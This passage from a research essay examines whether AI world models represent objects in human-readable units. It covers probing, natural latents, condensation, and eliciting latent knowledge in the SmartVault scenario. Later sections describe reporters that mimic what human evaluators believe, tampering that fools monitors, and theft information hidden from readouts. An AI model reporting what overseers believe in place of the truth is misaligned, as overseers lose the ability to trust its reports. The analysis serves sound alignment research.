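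The objection that Hildebrandt and colleagues raised about infants also applies to the perturbation readout, even for visible objects. The readout uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it cannot show that any part of the network represents an object. A correct outline can still be useful, but in a fully legible model people could also find the part that represents an object, which requires looking inside the network.

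### What a trained probe finds

The usual way to look inside a trained world model is to train a probe. If the probe is accurate, the network's activity contains the information the probe was trained to find. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that the network may not use this information, which could be left over from an earlier step.

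Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that what a probe can read from a network's activity can differ greatly from what affects the network's answer. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, then fitted probes to read the total from individual patches. They also copied a patch's activity from the run for one picture into the run for another to see whether the answer would change. In the middle layers, probes could recover only a little about the total from a patch containing a shape. Yet copying such a patch's activity from a picture with two shapes into the run for a picture with one changed the answer from one to two. In the last layers, probes read the total from these patches with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying their activity had no effect.

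A researcher who used only the probes would have looked in the wrong layers. The network was small and the pictures were artificial, but Huang and Chang found the same pattern in all 20 pairs they tried. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result. Removing features that both a probe and the model used changed the model's output far more often than removing features that only the probe used.

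Labels can also cause errors, because a probe may learn a distinction from them that the network does not make. Li and colleagues trained their same-object probe on outlines drawn by people. Singal found that such a probe groups a mug's handle with the mug as readily as it groups two patches of the mug. The network may represent the handle and the mug as one object, or the probe may have learned from the labels that mugs include their handles. The type of probe also affects the size of the measured effect. Singal tried three types on one network, and all showed binding weakening with distance, but the drop in probability from near pairs to distant ones ranged from 0.19 to 0.44.

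The evidence that DINOv2 uses the signal comes from shuffling it among the patches of an image. The network's score for separating individual objects then fell from 35 to 28 per cent, and its error on its original training task rose by about nine per cent. The second result is more useful because that task involves no outlines drawn by people. Still, shuffling part of a network's activity might do some harm whatever that part encodes, and Li and colleagues say they have not established that grouping patches improves performance on other tasks.

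A perturbation readout avoids some of these problems. It doesn't learn from labels, and it can't pick up leftover information because it registers only what changes the prediction. But it misses anything the model represents without expressing it in the next frame, and people must think of a perturbation for each question. For example, pushing a diamond would not distinguish it from a fake of the same size and weight.

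Researchers could combine the two approaches. They could first use pokes to establish that a model's predictions treat something as one object, then copy activity between runs, as Huang and Chang did, to find where the network represents it. Aw and colleagues took a small step in this direction. They found that in ZWM's deeper layers, the patch on a moving object draws more heavily on the patches showing the hand than on background or random patches. They caution that this measures the network's computation only indirectly, and that further work is needed to show whether those connections cause its predictions.

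## When one system's concepts can be translated into another's

The fourth premise is that a model is easier to translate into human concepts if it uses the same units as people. Whether a translation exists at all depends on how the model's ontology is related to the human one, and a few researchers have studied this mathematically.

An early example is Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Suppose programmers give an AI a goal in terms of one model of the world, and the AI then adopts a better model. The goal might be to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, while the new model is a quantum one that doesn't mention atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and proposes to resolve it with a function *φ* that converts each state of the new model into probabilities over states of the old one. A second function,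 written *φ*<sup>−1</sup>, goes the other way. If the two functions are good, either model can stand in for the other:

*φ*<sup>−1</sup> *T*<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup> *φ* ≈ *T*<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup>

Here *T*<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup> and *T*<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup> are the old and new models' tables of how likely action *x* is to lead from one state to another. Translating a state of the new model into the old one, applying the action there and translating the result back should give roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

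De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to be at the right-hand end of a corridor. Its old model of the corridor has four positions, and its new one has five. The agent can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A search program that wasn't told which positions correspond matched the ends with the ends and divided the new model's middle position about equally between the old model's two inner ones, so the goal carried over. This was the best of ten runs, since the search often got stuck on worse answers, and de Blanc says the method is impractical for large models. The method also gives no way to tell in advance whether a good translation exists.

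### Same predictions, different variables

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a translation is certain to exist. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them with different latent variables. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of a series of numbers that Alice models as rolls of one biased die and Bob models with a complicated neural network. The two would offer the same odds on any bet about the next number, so their bets wouldn't reveal that they model the numbers differently.

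The set-up has three assumptions. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to some observations *X*, though they may disagree about others. They split these observations into the same parts, *X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> and so on. And each agent's latent variable accounts for all the dependence between the parts.

The third assumption is called mediation. A latent variable *Λ* satisfies it if the parts are independent of one another given its value:

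P(*X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>n</sub> | *Λ*) = P(*X*<sub>1</sub> | *Λ*) × … × P(*X*<sub>n</sub> | *Λ*)

The second condition, redundancy, is that each part alone is enough to work out the value of *Λ*. In symbols, there are functions *f*<sub>i</sub> such that

*Λ* = *f*<sub>i</sub>(*X*<sub>i</sub>) for every part *i*

In practice this holds only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell allow a small amount of uncertainty about *Λ*, measured in bits, to remain after someone has seen one part. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Someone can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once they know it, the details of one chunk don't help them predict the details of a distant one.

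A weaker form of redundancy requires only that someone can work out *Λ* when any one part is missing. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* calls this form cleaner but mostly uses the stronger one, which makes arguments more intuitive and gives better numerical bounds. The 2025 theorem also uses the stronger condition. Variables that meet it are called "strong natural latents".

### A mug and ten grains of sand

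Suppose a program measures how far ten patches on a mug move to the right between two video frames. The mug moves by 0, 10, 20 or 30 pixels, each equally likely, and each patch's measurement has its own random error of about one pixel. Someone who sees a measurement of 19.4 pixels for one patch can infer that the other measurements are about 20, so the measurements are not independent. But if they already know that the mug moved 20 pixels, they can learn only that patch's error from the 19.4, and nothing more about the other measurements. The displacement therefore satisfies mediation. Since it has four equally likely values, specifying it takes log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits.

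To recover the displacement with a patch missing, one can average the other nine measurements and round to the nearest ten. A single patch is nearly as good, because rounding goes wrong only if the error exceeds five pixels. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that happens less than once in a million measurements. Other candidates fail one condition or the other:

| Candidate variable | Makes the ten patches independent? | Recoverable from any nine patches? |
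|---|---|---|
| The mug's displacement | Yes | Yes |
| The full list of ten measurements | Yes | No, the missing patch's error is lost |
| The displacement and the first patch's error | Yes | No, not without the first patch |
| A constant | No | Yes |

Suppose we replace the mug with ten grains of sand, each of which moves 0, 10, 20 or 30 pixels independently of the others. If a variable can be recovered from any nine grains, changing how far the remaining grain moves cannot change the variable's value. Changing one grain at a time can turn any arrangement into any other, so the variable must have the same value for every arrangement. A constant satisfies both conditions, since the grains are already independent, but it contains no information. The grains as a group therefore have no quantity worth naming, whereas the mug has exactly one.

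### The theorem

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the three assumptions hold and Alice's latent is natural, then her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could therefore work out the value of Alice's.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Redundancy means that Alice's latent equals both *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) and *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>). Mediation means that *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent given the value of Bob's latent, so *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) and *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) are too. But two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they are constant, so Alice's latent has a fixed value once Bob's does.

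Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use the first part, *X*<sub>1</sub>, as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because nothing about *X*<sub>1</sub> remains uncertain once its value is known. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's even in this case, she must be able to work it out from *X*<sub>1</sub> alone and, by the same argument, from *X*<sub>2</sub> alone, which is the redundancy condition. They call their conditions the most general because no weaker ones can guarantee a translation if Alice knows nothing else about Bob. A translation may still exist without these conditions. The converse relies on Bob using a raw measurement as a concept, and Alice's latent might still be a function of his if he used a more ordinary concept.

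Small violations of the conditions weaken the result only slightly. After someone sees one patch of the mug, about two millionths of a bit of uncertainty about the displacement remains. By the theorem, at most about twice that much remains given Bob's latent. Wentworth and Lorell work through a case with more remaining uncertainty, in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Given the second batch, an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about which side came up more often in the first. By their theorem, at most about 0.12 bits remain given the coin's bias.

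This guarantee covers only variables that the parts very nearly determine, as each patch determines the mug's displacement. It doesn't cover a coin's exact bias, because even a thousand flips only give an estimate of it. The online version of *Natural Latents* announced a proof that would have connected the two cases, but later reported in an update that the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open.

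To apply the theorem to legibility, let Alice be a person and Bob an AI. Only the person's concept has to be natural. The AI does not need a slot for the mug, or any variable that resembles the mug's displacement. If the AI and the person make the same predictions about the patches, and the AI's variables explain why the patches move together, then the mug's displacement is a function of those variables. So, strictly speaking, a translation can exist even if the AI does not have the same units as people.

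However, the theorem puts no limit on how complicated the function is. Bob could store the displacement in encrypted form and still satisfy every assumption. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Having the same units could help with this. If the AI's own variable is also natural, each variable is a function of the other, so the two contain the same information and differ only in notation, like centimetres and inches. Even then, the AI might use a very awkward notation, so the theory does not establish that a translation is easy to find.

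### Are Spelke objects natural latents?

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* applies the theory to a wooden chair. Anyone who knows the chair's shape and the position and orientation of one part knows roughly where all the other parts are, so the chair's position and orientation are a natural latent over its parts. The chair's shape is a natural latent over time, because someone can observe it at any moment and the arrangements of the chair's parts at widely separated moments have little else in common. On this view, these two latents make it useful to think of the chair as one object. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* does the same for a teacup and suggests that nouns for rigid things refer to clusters of similar shapes and verbs to clusters of similar trajectories.

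Neither piece connects this to Spelke's principles, so the following comparison is an inference. The chair and the teacup are good examples because they are rigid, but cohesion does not require rigidity. A snake is cohesive, but the position of its head gives only a rough idea of where its tail is. The natural-latent argument therefore works best for a narrower class of things than infants seem to treat as objects.

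Cohesion may be more useful at an earlier step. If a book sits next to the mug, with ten patches of its own and a displacement independent of the mug's, no variable over all twenty patches meets the stronger redundancy condition while making the patches independent, because a patch of the mug reveals nothing about the book. The weaker condition allows a natural latent, but it is a single 4-bit variable that combines the two displacements and doesn't represent the mug and the book separately. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* acknowledges that when a scene contains several rigid objects, its definition produces one variable for all their shapes, although people want one for each object.

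The patches therefore have to be grouped before the theory can give a latent for each object, and cohesion is a rule for grouping them. This rule may not have to be built in, because a learner could test pairs of patches and group those that share a displacement, much as the readouts in the previous section group whatever moves with a poke. Either way, the result is a Spelke object, even in awkward cases such as a mug glued to a saucer, which counts as one object because the two share a single displacement.

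Continuity fits the conditions less neatly. An object's present position and velocity summarise most of what its past reveals about its future, so they come close to mediating between past and future. Redundancy is harder to satisfy. If a ball rolls behind a sofa at a steady speed, someone can work out its hidden position from how it went in and, later, from how it came out, so that position is a good candidate for translation. But if the ball might hit something behind the sofa and stop, how it went in no longer determines where it is, and translation is no longer guaranteed in just the case where people would most want to ask about its position.

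Contact is mainly relevant to whether objects are independent. If things affect one another only when they touch, the motions of a mug and a book on opposite sides of a table are unrelated unless something connects them, so a model can describe them with separate variables. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady et al., 2025) makes a related recommendation based on a different theory. To get a network to represent concepts separately, it proposes penalising the amount of information the network stores and the interactions between concepts when the network reconstructs an image. On synthetic images, this method separated objects about as well as models with more explicit assumptions about objects. These interactions happen inside the network, so they are only analogous to physical contact.

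Many natural latents are not objects. *Interoperable High Level Structures* gives the examples of a car's colour, visible on any small part of its body, and a tree's genome, which a biologist can sequence from any small part. The temperature and pressure of a gas are also natural latents. Liquids and sand in bulk presumably have comparable quantities, so the theory could cover spills and heaps, which the object principles describe badly.

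Kinds, such as dogs, are harder. A reader's comment on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* points out that a single atom can't show whether something is a dog, because the same atom could be in a cat. The reply accepts that neither version of redundancy suits most everyday concepts, since one atom is far too little and all but one is far more than necessary. A more reasonable condition would be that most random samples of, say, two per cent of the atoms are enough, but the simple form of this condition fails in some contrived examples.

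### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation offers another way to derive agreement between agents. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and clerks answer them from notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Once a visitor has asked all their questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag. The total amount of text fetched measures the effort required.

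Good notebooks store shared information once. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, it is better to put the equations in a third notebook tagged with both subjects. Otherwise the clerk must fetch the same material twice when a visitor asks about both. Putting everything in one large notebook is also wasteful, because the clerk must fetch all of it for every question.

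In the probabilistic version, the notebooks are latent variables, the questions are about certain given variables, and the quantity to minimize is the number of bits in the relevant latents. That number can't be less than the information in the answers. A set of latents that reaches this minimum for every combination of questions is a perfect condensation. Eisenstat proved that any two sets of latents close to the minimum must approximately correspond.

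The mug and the book show how condensation differs from a single natural latent. If each measurement is rounded to the nearest pixel, its random error takes about 2 bits and the whole measurement about 4. Answering a question about two patches of the mug from separate records takes 8 bits, because both records include the displacement. Storing the displacement once, with tags for all ten patches, and each error separately reduces this to 6 bits. For all ten patches, the totals are about 40 and 22 bits. When the book is added, a notebook containing both displacements would use 2 unnecessary bits whenever a question concerned only the mug, so the most efficient scheme has one notebook for each displacement. Condensation therefore identifies two objects here without anyone having grouped the patches first.

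This scene is idealised. Eisenstat's own *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) suggests that the colours at different points of a real visual scene often won't admit the kind of condensation for which the strongest results hold. Suppose one latent gives the rough position and shape of a tree, and others describe its branches. Matching the tree latent reliably between two agents requires being able to work it out without looking at any particular branch. This is possible if each branch is tiny compared with the tree. But if one large branch makes up much of the tree's outline, the tree latent is hard to separate from that branch's latent.

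In cases like this, a weaker kind of agreement may still hold. Eisenstat considers a random walk, a quantity that goes up or down by one random step at a time. One observer might summarise the walk by its values at certain moments, and another by its values at different moments. The two sets of values do not match one to one, but a few values from one set are enough to estimate each value in the other fairly well. If an AI's description of moving objects were related to ours in this way, a person could still translate it, but would have to combine several of the AI's variables to get each human variable.

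Demski also says that perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately, and that the theory leaves out how much computation it takes to get an answer once the clerk has the notebooks. A notebook written in code would therefore count as no worse than one in plain English. Like natural latents, condensation helps show whether two descriptions contain matching information, but it is much less help in showing whether a person could find the match.

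### Whether networks converge

There are theoretical reasons to expect training to produce natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell show that a natural latent is the smallest variable that makes the parts independent, so it is useful to a system that can pass on only a little information when it predicts one part from another. It is also the largest variable recoverable from each part alone, which makes it useful when inputs are unreliable or missing, as when a ball passes behind furniture.

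They also cite evidence that this happens in practice. Researchers find structures in neural networks that they recognise as human concepts, and engineers can often merge separately trained networks into one that works. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that different networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that convergence is largely the default.

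That conclusion seems too strong. Networks that engineers merge are often fine-tuned versions of the same original, so they start with much in common. Researchers who look for familiar concepts also have no easy way to count what they missed. Comparisons between networks usually measure whether both treat the same inputs as similar, and two networks can agree on this perfectly even if none of their variables match. Suppose one network stores an object's horizontal and vertical position as two numbers, and another stores the same two numbers rotated by 45 degrees. The distances between objects are identical in both, but reading the horizontal position from the second network requires both numbers.

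*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* reports a more direct but very small test. The authors ran a standard clustering program twice, from different starting points, on four measurements of about 150 iris flowers. Knowing a flower's cluster in one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty, out of about 1.57, about its cluster in the other, so the two sets of clusters largely matched. But the two "agents" were the same program run on the same data, so agreement was much easier than it would be between a person and a neural network.

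The image networks described earlier are evidence against automatic convergence, at least for objects. DINOv2 and MAE both learned from images without labels, but the same-object probe worked well on DINOv2, while on MAE it did only slightly better than always answering "different". Objects were presumably equally useful to both networks for describing images, yet the training objective strongly affected how clearly each network represented them, or at least how easily a probe could find them.

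Agreement between people is also weaker evidence than it looks that an AI will share their concepts. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* infers from the speed of word learning that words have few possible meanings. According to a reader's comment on that post, the number of possible meanings could be immense as long as children and adults have similar enough priors. An AI should arrive at the same concepts as people if the structure of the world leads every good learner to them, but it may not if people agree because they start with similar brains.

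### Three objections

The theorems assume that the agents make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell's results allow small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they require identical probabilities for the observations in question. In 2024 they wrote that they did not know how to handle agents whose predictions differ, and that their first attempt had failed. This is a problem because people want AI systems that predict better than they do. However, the agreement need only cover some observations. A person and an AI might agree about how the patches of a mug move in good light while disagreeing about next month's weather. Demski's *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) adds that the two agents may only need to agree that certain variables exist, such as the readings of scientific instruments, rather than on every question about them. Even so, no person has precise probabilities for the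 movement of ten patches, and nobody has yet worked out how far approximate human expectations can replace them.

A second objection is that many concepts depend on what people want or how they perceive. "Contaminated" makes sense only if someone wanted a thing kept clean, and "behind" requires a point of view. The statistics of water and bacteria alone do not define contaminated water as a category. An AI that predicts people well would have to represent their preferences, so it might still have the information needed to translate such words. Translating "contaminated" would then depend on its model of people as well as its model of water.

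Condensation makes this dependence explicit. Demski suggests treating the given variables as the questions an agent cares about, so two agents with different interests could start from different variables, and the theorem would then not apply to them. For example, a removal firm cares where a chair is, while a restorer cares which joints are loose. This objection is weakest for the basic properties of objects. The mug moved 20 pixels whatever anyone wants to do with it, and an AI could use that fact in almost any practical task involving mugs.

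The third objection is that there may be several reasonable places to draw an object's boundary. The parts of a squirrel move together, share a genome and serve the goals of one animal. These criteria usually agree, which is probably why people seldom have to choose between them. However, a tick in the squirrel's fur moves with the squirrel but has its own genome and goals. By Spelke's principles, it is part of the squirrel until it drops off, whereas a geneticist would exclude it. If biologists discovered that a squirrel's legs were a second species living in partnership with the rest, most people would still count one squirrel.

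Each criterion for drawing a boundary can give a natural latent over a different set of measurements, so natural latents do not determine which boundary is right. The squirrel's position is a natural latent over the locations of its parts, and its genome is a natural latent over samples of its cells. A person and an AI could therefore use the word "squirrel" for different concepts, even if each concept were perfectly translatable. They could discover the difference by asking whether the tick is part of the squirrel, but only if one of them thought of that case.

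## What readable objects would do for eliciting latent knowledge

The fifth premise is that easier translation helps people elicit what a model knows. To test it fairly, we can grant the other four. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor has a separate variable for each object in the building. Each variable holds the object's position and a number that stays with the object as it moves, and people can read both correctly. Before closing the vault for the night, the owner points at the diamond, and a guard writes down that it is object 7.

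### Four thefts

The table covers four thefts, assuming that the predictor has worked out what happens in each. The human simulator gives the answer a person would give after watching the footage.

| What happens | Question | What the object variables show | Human simulator | Do the object principles supply the concept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief carries the diamond out in view | Is the diamond on the pedestal? | Object 7 leaves through the door | No (right) | Yes |
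| A thief blocks the view and swaps the diamond for a replica | Is this the same diamond? | Object 7 leaves in a pocket and object 12 takes its place | Yes (wrong) | Yes |
| A thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond before the camera, then takes the diamond | Is the camera showing what is there? | Object 15, a flat panel, stops at the lens, and object 7 leaves | Yes (wrong) | Partly: they supply the panel and the diamond, but not the idea of a picture |
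| The owner's manager, who has the legal power to sell the diamond, secretly sells it and keeps the money | Does the owner still own it? | Nothing in the vault moves | Yes (wrong) | No |

When the thief carries the diamond out on camera, the object variables add nothing to what people can already see in the footage. Such cases are still useful for checking the readout, since people can see whether object 7 is where the readout places it.

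The object variables help most with the swap. The two stones look identical, so inspecting the pedestal won't reveal the theft. The question is whether the stone there now is numerically the same as the original, and continuity gives a definite answer. It is the owner's stone only if a connected path leads to it from the stone that was there before.

But continuity supplies only the concept of the same stone, and the predictor still has to work out whether the stone was swapped. Meltzoff and Moore attribute to young infants the rule that a stationary object is the same one if it is in the same place. A tracker that followed this rule and received only pictures of the thief's back would label the replica as object 7. To detect the swap, the predictor has to infer it from other evidence, such as a planned sequence of actions in which the vault's own machinery makes the exchange. Training rewards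 that inference only if the swap eventually affects the footage. If the replica is perfect and nobody ever tests it, a predictor that misses the swap forecasts the footage just as well, and there may be no latent knowledge to elicit.

With the screen, a lot depends on how the owner phrases the question. Answering "Where is object 7?" correctly doesn't require any idea of what a picture is, but answering "Is the camera showing what is there?" does, and the principles of cohesion, continuity and contact don't relate an image to the thing it depicts. Infants also seem to apply these principles to shadows, so a system built on them might give a pictured diamond its own variable if the diamond moved separately from the rest of the picture. The owner would then find two diamonds in the model and would need the number 7 to know which one to ask about.

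The diamond can change owners without anything in the vault moving. At most, the object variables would show a pen moving across paper in an office elsewhere. Whether this transfers the diamond depends on the law and on whether the signer had the power to sell it. The predictor might represent these facts if they affected later footage, for instance because the buyer will come to collect the diamond, but it would need variables beyond those for objects.

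### Penalising the human simulator

The direct translator and the human simulator answer every training question equally well. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for some other property on which they differ, so that developers can add a penalty for it:

total loss = error on the training questions + *λ* × penalty

Here *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. If the labels contain no mistakes, training favours the reporter with the smaller penalty.

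Complexity might distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. The simulator has to contain a model of how people understand the world, while the translator needs only a function for each human concept. The difference should be larger if each reporter answers a single narrow type of question, such as which places contain diamonds, because the translator then needs very few concepts but the simulator still needs nearly the whole human model. With a very large predictor, however, the translator could eventually become more complex than the simulator, because the human model has a fixed size and the translation grows with every layer of physics between the predictor's variables and ours. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the layers can't go on forever, but they find it plausible that translation is already complicated for existing networks.

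This counterexample would be much weaker if the predictor's units matched people's. Suppose it takes a million parameters to specify how people understand the world. Translating from atoms might take ten million, but "look up object 7 and check whether it is above the pedestal" might take a few hundred, however large the rest of the predictor becomes.

Object units could also shorten dishonest reporters. One such reporter would find objects in the predicted footage, check whether one that looks like a diamond is on the pedestal, and check for obvious photographs over the lens. It would contain no model of human beliefs, yet it could agree with people on all the training cases, and the fakes that fool people would fool it too. It would be longer than the honest lookup, but by much less than a full human simulator would be. The penalty would then have to separate two fairly short programs,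 and small details of how the developers measure complexity could decide the result.

Another candidate is computation time. The human simulator has to run inference through the entire human model to answer a single question, while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already inferred. Christiano and colleagues describe two ways this could fail. If the predictor has 10<sup>13</sup> variables, even a quick operation adds up when the translator repeats it on many of them. And if inference in the human model is easy in the training cases, the simulator needs only a fixed amount of computation, which a long enough translation will exceed. They consider this counterexample much less discouraging than their earlier ones, because a clever choice of training cases might make the simulator's work hard enough. Those cases would have to be hard only for the simulator, whereas a question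 about an encrypted message, for example, might defeat both reporters.

For questions about objects, matching units would largely remove this problem. The translator would read only one or two variables, so the computation it needs wouldn't grow with the predictor, and even easy inference in the human model takes more computation than that. Training could still produce the reporter that looks for a diamond in the footage, since that reporter also needs little computation.

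A third proposal penalises the reporter for depending on downstream variables, which are those the predictor computes late. The human simulator needs the predicted footage, which is computed last, while the direct translator can use earlier variables. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and puts up a fake screen that later rips. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator also needs the predicted rip, because a person would notice the theft only then. Developers would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could start from the predictor's earliest variables and redo the rest of the prediction itself.

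In the counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera so well that nobody could ever notice, and will take the diamond only if the tampering works. Once the predictor has modeled the tampering, its calculations already imply that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. The fastest reporter stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is. In this case it stops early and reports that nobody has stolen the diamond.

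This counterexample depends on the order in which the predictor reaches its conclusions, so a shorter translation doesn't weaken it. Developers could instead require the reporter to read object 7's position at the time the question is about, so that it cannot stop early. This goes further than a penalty, because the developers themselves would choose what the reporter reads.

Matching units would undermine another of the report's proposals, which is to penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. An honest reporter, or direct translator, is fitted to one predictor's variables, and its answers become meaningless if those variables change. A human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it works with almost any predictor. But if every predictor used the same standard object variables, a direct translator would also work with all of them, and the penalty would no longer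 favour it.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

In their 2026 paper, Friedl and colleagues prove that developers cannot be certain of getting an honest system in this way. They call an agent robustly capable on a set of situations if its behaviour is optimal in each of them. An answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest if, given what the agent has observed, no other value is more probable according to the agent's own model:

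P(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ P(*Y* = *ŷ* | observations) for every value *ŷ*

An evaluation simulator is an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluator believes. If the evaluator is a person, the agent is called a human simulator.

The theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training situations, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. A related theorem covers evaluators whose mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn. In that case, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

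The proof compares giving a point for the true answer with giving a point for agreeing with the evaluator. During training the evaluator is always right, so the same behaviour is optimal under both rules. The strategy might therefore produce an agent that always maximises agreement with the evaluator. When a thief fools the evaluator by putting a good enough picture in front of the camera, that agent gives the same wrong answer as the evaluator.

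Friedl and colleagues set aside ontology mismatch by assuming that the world and the agent's model have the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. This is the best result that matching units could achieve, and training would still have to make the agent honest. Shared variables do make it possible to say what honesty requires. Without them, a question could be about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model, and Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would even be in that case.

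The theorem relies mostly on the assumption of indifference, and it does not give the probability of the bad outcome. A training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one. Changes to a network's architecture count as part of the strategy, so the theorem can still apply to a network that designers have constrained to use object variables. It no longer applies only if the constraint gives the developers good reason to rule out the evaluation simulator.

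A fixed readout might provide such a reason. Suppose that instead of training a reporter, the developers write a rule that the answer is "yes" if object 7 is above the pedestal. No evaluator scores the answers, so training does not reward agreement with one. The rule could still give the same answers as an evaluation simulator if object 7's variable held the position that the footage suggests, perhaps because the predictor uses that position to draw the next frame. But the developers would know which variable to investigate, whereas a trained reporter might get its answers from anywhere in the network. They could change that variable and see what happens to the forecast.

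This advantage disappears if the developers choose the readout by its answers. If they try fifty readouts and keep those that agree with human labels, one that describes the footage passes as easily as one that describes the vault. The same problem arises if they fine-tune the predictor until object 7's position matches the labels. Friedl and colleagues' main result covers feedback that depends only on behaviour, and they suggest that future work use interpretability methods to provide feedback. A fixed readout falls outside the theorem only if the developers have evidence that doesn't depend only on behaviour, and the theorem doesn't establish how good that evidence must be.

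Some training methods may make honest answers more likely without guaranteeing them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds to each training example a description of the evaluator who scores it, then describes a stricter evaluator when the model is used. In one small test, a model checked people's one-digit sums and was rewarded for agreeing even when the sums were wrong. It accepted 21.6 per cent of the wrong sums with this method, compared with 47.9 per cent without it. The results varied widely, and three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree.

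### A readout may describe the footage

A readout based on virtual pokes works on images, so it may describe the footage rather than the vault. In the theft with the screen, the predicted footage contains a diamond on a pedestal. The readout might outline that diamond perfectly, even though it is only part of the thief's picture.

The best reply is that the result of a poke also depends on what the predictor represents about the scene. If it represents a real diamond, pushing one patch of the diamond should move only the diamond. If it represents a flat panel in front of the lens, the same push should move the whole panel, including the pictured pedestal, and the outline of what moved would reveal the fake.

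Researchers could test this, but they would need a different predictor from the ones they have experimented on so far. The Zero-shot World Model cannot retain earlier frames, so it would have no record of the panel's arrival. The reply also fails if the thief sends a false signal down the camera's cable, because there would be no panel to push. People would then have to read the predictor's internal state before it generates the footage.

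### The theft may be stored somewhere else

Even accurate outlines and positions can leave out important information. A predictor's object variables might show object 7 on the pedestal while other numbers that also feed into the forecast record the theft. The SmartVault's search would make this worse, because if it selects plans for which the variables show object 7 staying on the pedestal, it will favour any plan that moves the diamond without changing those variables.

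Designers could make the predictor's inferences affect its forecast only through the object variables. But a realistic forecast would also need numbers for things such as lighting and liquids, and the predictor could learn to encode information about the theft in those numbers.

A more useful reply is that researchers can check which variables the forecast depends on. The screen that later rips would be a good test. A predictor that correctly forecasts an empty pedestal behind the rip must represent the theft somewhere. Researchers could move object 7 from the robber's bag back to the pedestal in the model and see whether the forecast now shows a diamond through the hole. If it does, the forecast depends on the object variable. If the forecast still shows an empty pedestal, it depends on information elsewhere in the model, and nobody should rely on the readout. The test only works for thefts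 that eventually become visible. People would have to assume that the predictor represents other thefts in the same way.

### Many important questions are not about objects

The harms people fear most from a capable AI may be more like the secret sale than the swapped diamond. Someone might ask whether a guard intends to help the thief, whether the vault's software contains a back door, or whether a contract gives away control of a company. An intention has no outline that a readout could detect. Software doesn't obey continuity, since a program can appear on a second computer without leaving the first, and asking which copy is the original usually makes little sense.

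Christiano and colleagues think honest answers to even the narrowest questions may be enough to define acceptable goals for a very general and powerful AI. If they are right, a reliable readout of physical facts would be more useful than the list above suggests. An owner who knows who is in the building, whether they are unharmed and whether anyone has touched the cameras can investigate the contracts by ordinary means. But this helps only if the owner has time to investigate before a contract or a piece of software does damage. Spelke's other proposed systems of core knowledge, for agents and social beings, might supply some of the missing concepts, but that argument would need its own evidence.

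### Putting questions to a language model's activations

Researchers can also ask a language model questions about a network's internal state. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a language model, which they called oracles, to answer questions about its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In one test, other models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. The best oracles equalled or beat every existing method on three of four tasks. But oracles often guess wrongly, and because nobody trained them to express uncertainty, they tend to answer even when they have little evidence.

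People can ask an oracle about ownership or intentions, which no object readout covers. But an oracle is also a trained reporter, and Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on questions whose answers they could get from the text, so it faces the same problem as the SmartVault's reporter. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks, descriptions of activations seem to add nothing to what the describing model could get from the input text. Such descriptions are much like a readout that describes only the footage.

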